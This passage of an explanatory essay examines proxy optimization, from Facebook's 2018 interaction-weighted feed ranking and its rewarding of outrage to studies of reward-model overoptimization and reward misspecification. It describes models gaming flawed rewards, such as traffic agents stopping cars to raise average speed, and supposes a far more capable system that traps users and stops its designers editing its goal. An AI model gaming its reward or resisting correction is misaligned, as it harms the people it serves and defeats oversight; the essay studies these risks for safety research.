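| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts agree on these figures, except that Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for accepting an event invitation. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

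Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 60 likes and two significant comments, all from friends, whose interactions count at full value. It scores 60 + 60 = 120 points. An article about immigration starts an argument in which strangers write 20 significant comments to each other. It scores 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points. The lower weight for strangers was meant to favour friends, but a comment counted for so much more than a like that a modest quarrel could still outscore the baby photo. The formula also gave an insult as many points as a condolence message of the same length.

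Users had told Facebook they placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw resharing as between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook nevertheless counted a reshare with a few words added as equal to 30 likes. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the document describing the surveys doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

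### Less time, and no measurable gain in well-being

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. At the end of January 2018 he told investors that changes made in the previous quarter, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. That drop came before most of the effects of the new ranking. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined after the new ranking too, but according to a 2019 internal note that Metz cites, people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook.

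Facebook accepted that users would spend less time on the platform, which a pure engagement maximizer wouldn't do. But the company still got some of what it wanted, because the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day.

Facebook also tested whether the change had made users better off. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. This null result is unusually informative because the margin of error would be only about 0.01 standard deviations if the two groups were equal in size, or about 0.02 if a tenth of the people were in the comparison group. For comparison, leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020 improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. In another 2018 test, 0.5% more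 people reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook under the new ranking.

Center for the Digital Future's *Facebook needs a Surgeon General’s warning* predicted at the time of the announcement that emphasizing meaningful interactions wouldn't make users happier. The prediction was about right, judging by Facebook's own figures.

### Rewarding anger

The new score affected what people wrote. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. He cited an article called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments were long enough to count as significant, they added as much to the score as 480,000 likes from the same people. Peretti said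 his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change, which gave him a motive to complain, but Facebook's researchers found similar problems.

In November 2018 one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. The author warned that some publishers would choose profit over their readers' well-being. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a separate 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

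Political parties adapted too. In April 2019 Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how negative their posts had become.

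These failures are adversarial because Facebook's formula rewarded comments and people outside the company worked out how to provoke them. Their adaptation also limits what Facebook's well-being survey can show, since people without the new ranking were still reading posts by the same publishers and parties.

Some of the trouble began before Facebook tried to serve welfare. According to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), Facebook had been weighting emoji reactions, including the angry face, at five times a like since 2017. A staff member had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait (Machine Learning Times, *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*). The MSI score kept the fivefold weight for reactions and added a much larger one for comments.

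### How quickly Facebook fixed it

Facebook corrected several of these faults, but not equally fast.

| Fault | When staff reported it | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people in India using the Android app each day | April 2018 | Used a mix of MSI and more video in 11 countries by the end of September 2018 |
| Harmful posts spreading through long chains of reshares | April 2019 | Removed a boost for such posts on civic and health topics in spring 2020 |
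| Angry reactions going to low-quality and toxic posts | By 2019 | Cut the angry face to 1.5 points, then planned to cut it to zero around October 2020 |
| Negative comments bringing publishers more clicks | November 2018 | Removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts in 2021 |

Facebook took about five months to deal with a loss of daily users and one to three years to deal with anger and misinformation. This may be partly because a drop in users is easier to diagnose, but Zuckerberg also resisted some of the fixes. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the fixes, proposed removing the boost for long reshare chains from all kinds of posts. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a sign that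 people were getting something good out of the site, but now a fall in MSI was a reason not to launch a change that would improve it.

The corrections seem to have worked where Facebook made them. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, says that reducing the weight of the angry reaction limited the spread of low-quality and toxic posts, and that surveys had shown people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. But welfare wasn't the only consideration, as staff choosing between a weight of zero and half a point asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

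Facebook, now Meta, disputes much of this account. The company wrote in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) that it had based the 2018 change on extensive research showing that people get more out of engaging with people they know than out of passive consumption. A spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested three versions before launch, and that MSI wasn't a "sea change" because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares.

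The spokesman's point is fair, but the critics inside Facebook made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded angry posts. The spokeswoman's point makes the episode a weaker test. If Facebook mostly reweighted the same kinds of engagement, it hadn't moved very far toward optimizing welfare, and we can't infer from either the bad results or the lack of an effect on well-being what a more serious attempt would do.

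### What platform staff have learned

Surveys and quality ratings are more serious attempts, because they add information that engagement doesn't contain. A quality rating scores an item regardless of who sees it. For example, paid raters may judge how informative an article is, or a classifier may estimate whether it is clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give such ratings substantial weight, and that workshop participants generally believed many of them make people more likely to keep using the platform long term.

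Many participants had also found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. Facebook users were less likely to call a post "good for the world" if it was among the 1 or 2% with the widest reach. Extremal Goodhart would produce this pattern, because popularity would track value less well among the most popular posts. But those posts also reached more people who hadn't chosen to follow their authors, and these people may judge posts more harshly.

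Adding quality ratings can more than make up for this. When researchers working with Meta gave people chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual ranking, which combined quality terms with engagement predictions, did better on this measure than the chronological feeds.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. One platform reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their real answers. Ranking by predictions can still help when the correlation is this low. If predicted and real answers both follow bell curves, keeping the top one in 150 posts by predicted answer would raise the average real answer by about 0.56 standard deviations (0.2 × 2.8). By comparison,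 Twitter's engagement ranking raised stated preference by only 0.06 standard deviations over a chronological feed in Milli and colleagues' survey.

Facebook's tests support the same conclusion. Adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days. In another test, the company trained a model on signs of dislike, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using this model raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory posts by 8 to 10%.

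A survey answer can also become a bad proxy. Participants noted that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies demoting what it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the answers were weaker evidence of what users independently valued than the question suggests.

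The larger problem is that companies keep the signals that make them money. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms care about engagement only as a means to retention, which is whether people keep using the product. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. Companies would be much less likely to keep a survey model that made people happier but led them to leave the app. Retention is a slower and probably better proxy than clicks, but it also counts users who stay out of habit or feel stuck because all their friends are on the app.

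None of these changes has had much effect on broad measures of welfare. Participants agreed that most ranking changes barely affect satisfaction with a platform. Effects on well-being and polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Changes with a narrow aim, such as reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, do better.

### Ranking by what users say they value

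Some researchers have tried leaving engagement out of the final ranking. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system in which a user of X can set a slider from −1 to 1 for each of the 19 basic values in Epstein and colleagues' survey. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplies each score by its slider setting and adds the results. This formula has the same form as X's own, with values in place of predicted actions.

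The first experiment tested whether people could tell the difference. The researchers took about 270 posts from the feed of each of 141 X users and ranked them by a value the user held strongly. Shown this ranking and X's side by side without labels, users correctly identified the one based on their value 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognized their feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider, but only about 62% of the time if they had changed more. People who could set all 19 mostly chose settings that resembled their answers to a questionnaire about their values, with an average correlation of 0.39.

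So users can express some of what they value and get a feed that visibly reflects it. The experiments lasted one session and didn't test whether anyone was better off or would have kept using such a feed. They also gave an early sign of how this proxy might go wrong. After the re-ranking, posts expressed each of the 19 values more strongly on average, because posts that express no values score zero. A joke or a photo of lunch may be what a user wants from a friend, but it would rank below a moralizing post. If a platform adopted the system, people who write for reach would presumably learn to moralize more.

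*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares what young Americans say they want with how they behave. Participants aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

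The researchers excluded people who showed no gap, so we can't use the final sample to estimate how common it is. The recruitment figures are more useful, and they show that 34 of 38 eligible people reacted to low-quality news after giving it at most one coin. That share is striking, although a single careless like was enough to count.

In interviews, the 20 participants then built a news feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying, though people often prefer things they have made. The feeds included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, which slightly eases the worry that feeds based on stated preferences would show people only their own side. But designing a feed for someone else may reflect what people think is proper more than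 what they would want to read themselves.

### Failure or repair

Facebook's experience is good evidence that a proxy chosen to improve welfare can still fail. The company started from research on well-being, surveyed tens of thousands of people and tested the score before launch. Within a year, its staff were reporting that the score rewarded outrage. This didn't require extreme optimization. A small team had set a handful of weights by hand, and much of the remaining optimization came from publishers and political parties noticing what worked.

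But MSI was a poor implementation of the idea behind it. The research favoured contact between close friends, and Facebook could have given points only for that. Instead it chose a score that would also revive commenting in general, and angry comments were the easiest to revive. A company less interested in the total number of comments might have avoided the worst effects. If we expect commercial developers to choose proxies under deadlines and with mixed motives, though, MSI is a realistic example.

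Measurements so far show that the content got worse, but not that users' welfare did. Staff found that the new ranking rewarded angrier posts, while the best test of well-being showed no change in either direction. That result is nowhere near a degenerate outcome, though the test compared two groups of the platform's users and could have missed a decline that affected everyone.

The case for optimism is that people noticed the faults and could fix them. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and later added surveys. Facebook stopped giving posts points for angry reactions. These repairs depended on evidence from outside the score, including surveys, complaints from publishers and researchers' conversations with political parties. They were also simple to make once someone with authority agreed, because a ranking formula can't stop an engineer from changing its weights. Facebook's long delays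 happened partly because managers didn't want to lose interactions.

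## What limits the damage, and whether a stronger optimizer would meet those limits

Several things besides the ease of changing a ranking formula keep feeds from a degenerate outcome. Users can leave, and a company earns little from people who don't keep coming back. People make most of the posts, and they make them for other people. Other activities also compete for users' limited time. Field evidence supports some of these limits, while others are guesses. A much more capable system might not run into any of them.

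### What the option to leave protects

In the two-selves model, a user who forecasts her own behaviour correctly opens the app only if she expects to gain from it. A platform that maximizes engagement therefore pushes her gain down to zero but no lower. How much protection this gives her depends on what else she could be doing. In the first example, a session contained ten items she wanted, worth 15 units in total. She will put up with unwanted items as long as those 15 units match what the same time would bring her elsewhere. If W is again the value of her alternatives in the time one item takes, then

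longest session she will accept = 15/W

With W = 1, that is 15 items. If her friends stop going out and W falls to 0.5, it is 30 items. At W = 0.1 it is 150, provided the platform can find content compulsive enough to hold her that long. In each case she is exactly as well off on the app as off it, but a lower W means that life off the app is worse, so being able to leave protects her less.

Companies react when users leave, and Facebook responded to a loss of daily users much faster than to anger and misinformation. There is much less evidence that users leave once an app stops being good for them, and many students who would prefer a world without Instagram use it because everyone else does. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the most engaged users. They offer no data on this, but if they are right, a company gets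 little warning before its heaviest users quit.

There is also some field evidence that the need to keep users for months limits the damage. The long-run results of YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's removal of clickbait penalties suggest that a company that waits long enough will find that some junk reduces engagement. But retention also counts people who return only out of habit or because their friends are there.

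Other activities compete for users' time and clearly take up most of it for typical users, but not for the heaviest users, such as the person in Anderson and Wood's study who spent more than ten hours a day on Instagram.

The idea that human authorship limits the damage is mostly conjecture. The earlier argument that choosing among existing posts falls well short of designing them assumed a bell curve and did not compare human-made feeds with generated ones. Correction from outside is much better documented, but it is slow. Meta agreed to change its apps for teenagers only after it had lost two jury trials and was several days into a third.

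### A capable system with a little concern for people

Suppose the optimizer is instead the kind of system that Soares and Christiano argued about, far more capable than people, with goals of its own and a very small weight on human welfare. It wouldn't depend on subscribers or advertisers, so it would have no commercial need for anyone to return. It could make a stimulus for each person instead of choosing from a list. With enough control over the world, it could lower W for everyone or prevent people from leaving, and it could stop its designers from editing its goal. A day would still have 24 hours, but that limit would protect people only if they had something else to do and were free to do it.

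These are conjectures about a system nobody has built. A scale that separates a disappointing product from a disaster helps in judging how bad its effects would be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose one in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, using two reference points. The *baseline value* is how well things go if nobody deploys the system. The *orthogonal value* is how well things go if the course of the world has nothing to do with what people want. Roughly, that would be a world without the improvements people have made, or without the match between people and their planet that evolution produced, such as air they can breathe. The further a system's performance falls from the baseline toward the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. They use the orthogonal value instead of the worst possible outcome because they are worried about a system that pursues something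 else, not one that wants to hurt people.

If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an app that cancels out its own benefit leaves its user at 100, and an Instagram that students would pay $10 a month to be rid of leaves them very slightly lower. A system that kept everyone in constant pleasure and removed the rest of life might score well above 100 if welfare is pleasant experience, but close to 0 if welfare requires friendship and knowledge. Philosophers' disagreement about welfare makes little difference to how we judge most changes to a feed, but an enormous difference to how we judge what a very strong optimizer would do.

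### How much a small weight restrains

A small weight on welfare might seem to guarantee gentle optimization. Suppose the system ranks its plans by

score = its own goal + w × its idea of human welfare

and w is one in a million. The system will then give up at most a millionth of a unit of its own goal for each unit of human welfare. But if several plans serve its own goal equally well, it will choose the one with the highest welfare term, however small w is. A small weight limits what the system will spend on people, but it doesn't limit how hard the system searches for the best way to spend it.

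This supports Soares's side. If the system's idea of our good is slightly wrong, it could use the few resources it sets aside for us on an extreme version of the wrong thing, as in his fish example. But Christiano means concern for the *preferences* of weaker beings. If the system gives weight to what people already want, it will give low scores to plans that trap them or change their tastes, and sparing them takes very few of its resources. We can learn almost nothing from today's feeds about which kind of concern training would produce, since X's formula only predicts what people will do next.

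A system might also optimize a minor goal only lightly. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when an agent always moves in the direction that raises its proxy reward fastest, it gains less and less of that reward per unit of distance. Stopping early can therefore avoid the stretch where the true reward falls while giving up little proxy reward. The 2026 paper on catastrophe by Marklund and colleagues includes a related theorem, Goldilocks' Law: however little information designers can pass on about what they want, some proxy combined with some amount of optimization pressure does better than the best agent with no information at all. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that every proxy has a safe amount of pressure, and nothing about simply maximizing a score makes a system stop at a safe amount.

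### Whether better understanding would help

The platform in the two-selves model harms its user because it can't tell interest from compulsion. A far more capable system probably could, since it might understand welfare much better than any count of clicks or minutes. But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent knows its environment perfectly and still maximizes the proxy that its designers gave it. Their theorem is about how much information on people's wishes has to get into that proxy:

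bits needed ≥ D/a

Here a is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried. D is the gap between the lowest acceptable value and roughly what an agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary goal.

Suppose the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, and a is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which any large company could supply. If an arbitrary goal yields only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the minimum rises to about 62 megabytes, which is still manageable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices were unattainable, which would take an impractical amount of information.

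Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rare acceptable futures are among all those a powerful system could bring about. It also depends on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. They relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but they still treat unrelated groups of outcomes as independent. An optimist can reply that human wishes are much more regular than this. Someone who would hate to lose one friend would probably hate to lose another, and a system might learn such patterns from fairly little data. The system would still have to use those patterns to choose its goal, not just to predict people.

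Marklund and colleagues also suggest that a system could keep learning people's preferences while it acts. It would then not rely on one fixed proxy, but preferences are harder to use as a guide if the system is changing them.

### Simulated recommenders that change tastes

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they see. They trained a model on these users' past behaviour to predict how their preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed. They then compared the predicted preferences with what they call "safe shifts", including the user's initial preferences and those she would have developed under random recommendations.

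They trained both short-sighted recommenders and ones that used reinforcement learning to account for later rewards. For each type, they compared ordinary versions with versions penalized for moving users away from the safe shifts. The penalized recommenders stayed significantly closer to those shifts. At least in simulation, a designer can predict how a recommender will influence people's tastes and train it to influence them less.

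The result doesn't show how much real feeds change people. Carroll and colleagues hope that their method will work on real data because it learns how preferences change instead of assuming a rule. But they note that human preferences have no ground truth, and their method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. Someone also has to decide which shifts are safe. A person's tastes after months of random posts aren't obviously more her own than those after months of good recommendations. A ban on changing her tastes would also prevent her from discovering that she likes jazz.

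In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's later simulation, the algorithm that did best on a company's model of a user served the simulated user badly, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on such models. Neither simulation is evidence that a commercial recommender has learned to manipulate people's preferences. Together they suggest that designers have a workable method for preventing such manipulation, but that its success depends on how accurately it models the user.

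### How the true score changes under pressure

Researchers can vary optimization pressure much more easily with language models than with feeds. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its scores to steer a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this steering gets stronger. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They then trained smaller proxy models on labels from the large one. One way they applied pressure was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

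As n increased, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, they found that

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, the divergence used earlier to measure selection in feeds. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

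For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score peaks when picking the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, it is still at 93% of its peak, and it doesn't fall back to its starting level until about 200 billion. On a curve like this, the score can start falling early but take far more optimization to lose all its gains.

Gao and colleagues think the fall was mainly caused by extremal failure, in which strong selection favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more training data made the problem less severe. They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The more capable model didn't exploit the proxy's errors more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

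They also worked out what would happen if developers kept collecting fresh feedback, which is similar to platform staff correcting a ranking formula. For reinforcement learning, the curve would become

gold score = d(α − β ln(d/k))

after k rounds of retraining the proxy. Ten rounds would put the peak ten times as far out and make it ten times as high. This relies on the coefficients staying the same from one round to the next, which they didn't test, and they expect the gains to stop at some number of rounds. It also requires a system that lets people keep correcting it.

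Later work helps explain how much pressure a proxy can take. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in the true score:

greatest improvement ≈ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(pM))

More optimization pressure can't help once the pressure K, measured as a divergence, exceeds ln(pM), because the human comparisons behind the proxy then contain too little information about which answers are best. M is the number of those comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

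They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the best true score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth is very slow in either case. Increasing the data 500-fold allows only about six more nats of pressure. A company that asked its users 500 times as many survey questions could therefore safely optimize its ranking for the answers only somewhat harder. Because the judge was a model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the results leave out any gap between what people say in surveys and what is good for them.

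### Not every curve rises and falls

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that with a fixed proxy and best-of-n selection, the true score changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to cause any decline. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer never does harm.

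Experiments have produced several of these shapes. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n selected from more answers. With a version based on pessimism about uncertain scores, accuracy kept rising over the range tested.

By contrast, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that got worse very early in its training. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on 84 test questions was 50%, 44% and 33%, while its proxy reward rose. That test set is small, but in a comparison on 320 questions before and after training, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The training method was routine, so a proxy can fail from the first steps without an extraordinary optimizer.

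A decline can also be sudden. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. More capable agents earned lower true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop came with an abrupt change in behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway went faster, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys. A designer who had seen only the smaller models' results would have had no warning of this. But in the video game, better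 agents also did better on the true reward, so added capability doesn't always lead to worse outcomes under a flawed proxy.

### Why a few points at low pressure are not enough

Suppose a company picks the most engaging of n rankings, and a ranking's welfare, from 0 to 1, equals the share of all rankings it beats on engagement. The median ranking then has a welfare of 0.5, and the most engaging has a welfare of 1. In a second case, the most engaging 0.1% of all rankings have a welfare of 0 and the rest are unchanged. The table gives the expected welfare of the ranking the company picks in each case.

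| Rankings compared | Top 0.1% as good as they look | Top 0.1% worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A researcher who compared at most ten rankings, with a margin of error of 0.02, couldn't tell the case that leads to the best possible ranking from the one that leads to a degenerate outcome. Adding people to the study would reduce the margin of error, but that helps only if the rare bad rankings have a detectable effect at low pressure. If one in a billion rankings were bad instead of one in a thousand, no realistic study of ten rankings would detect them.

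An early decline in welfare can mislead in the same way. Suppose welfare falls steadily from 1 to 0 as engagement rises, except that the most engaging 0.1% of rankings have a welfare of 1. Expected welfare is 0.50 for a ranking chosen at random, 0.10 for the most engaging of ten, and 0.63 for the most engaging of a thousand. So even if engagement ranking has made people worse off, stronger ranking might not make them worse still.

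Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But this was for the same system, with only n changing. They advise caution about extrapolating further, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and a model that could do so might break the trend.

Evidence from feeds is much thinner, since most experiments compare one engagement-ranked feed with one chronological feed. Two points can rule out at most one of Khalaf and colleagues' four shapes. Their theorem also assumes a fixed set of options, but creators change what they post in response to the ranking, so welfare on a real platform could switch between rising and falling more than once. Going from a feed to a system that can stop users from leaving is an even bigger step, because the kind of action available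 changes, not just the amount of selection.

### A test with several ranking strengths

A platform could measure much more of the curve than outsiders have seen. It would randomly assign users to five groups, with n set to 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100. For each place in a user's feed, the software would draw n posts at random from the user's usual shortlist and show the one with the highest predicted engagement. If the shortlist has 3,000 posts, n = 100 is about as selective as X's present ranking. All five groups would draw on the same mix of friends and strangers, so the comparison would avoid the main flaw of using a chronological feed as the baseline. The shortlist itself would already reflect some selection for engagement, so even the n = 1 group would see a partly optimized feed.

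The study should last at least a year and measure welfare every month in several ways, because mood, considered satisfaction and the amount people would have to be paid to leave can give different results. It should also let people set time limits in advance, which would help separate the use they want from the use they don't. For a margin of error of 0.02 standard deviations between any two groups, the company would need about 19,000 people in each group, or 96,000 in total, and more to allow for dropouts. That is feasible, since Facebook surveyed 100,000 people for its 2018 test.

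If welfare rose up to n = 100, today's ranking would be better for welfare than weaker versions of it, though some other target might do better. If welfare peaked at n = 10, the company would have found a decline caused by ordinary optimization. Assigning strengths to individual users would miss the effect on people who write posts, so the company should also give everyone in a country the same strength and vary it across a few comparable countries. Testing a ranking stronger than today's would require adult volunteers and a rule for stopping early if their welfare declines.

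The researchers should also predict the results for the strongest setting using only the weaker ones, and publish that prediction before they look at the results. If the prediction failed even between n = 30 and n = 100 on the same platform, we would have little reason to trust an extrapolation from feeds to a far more capable system.
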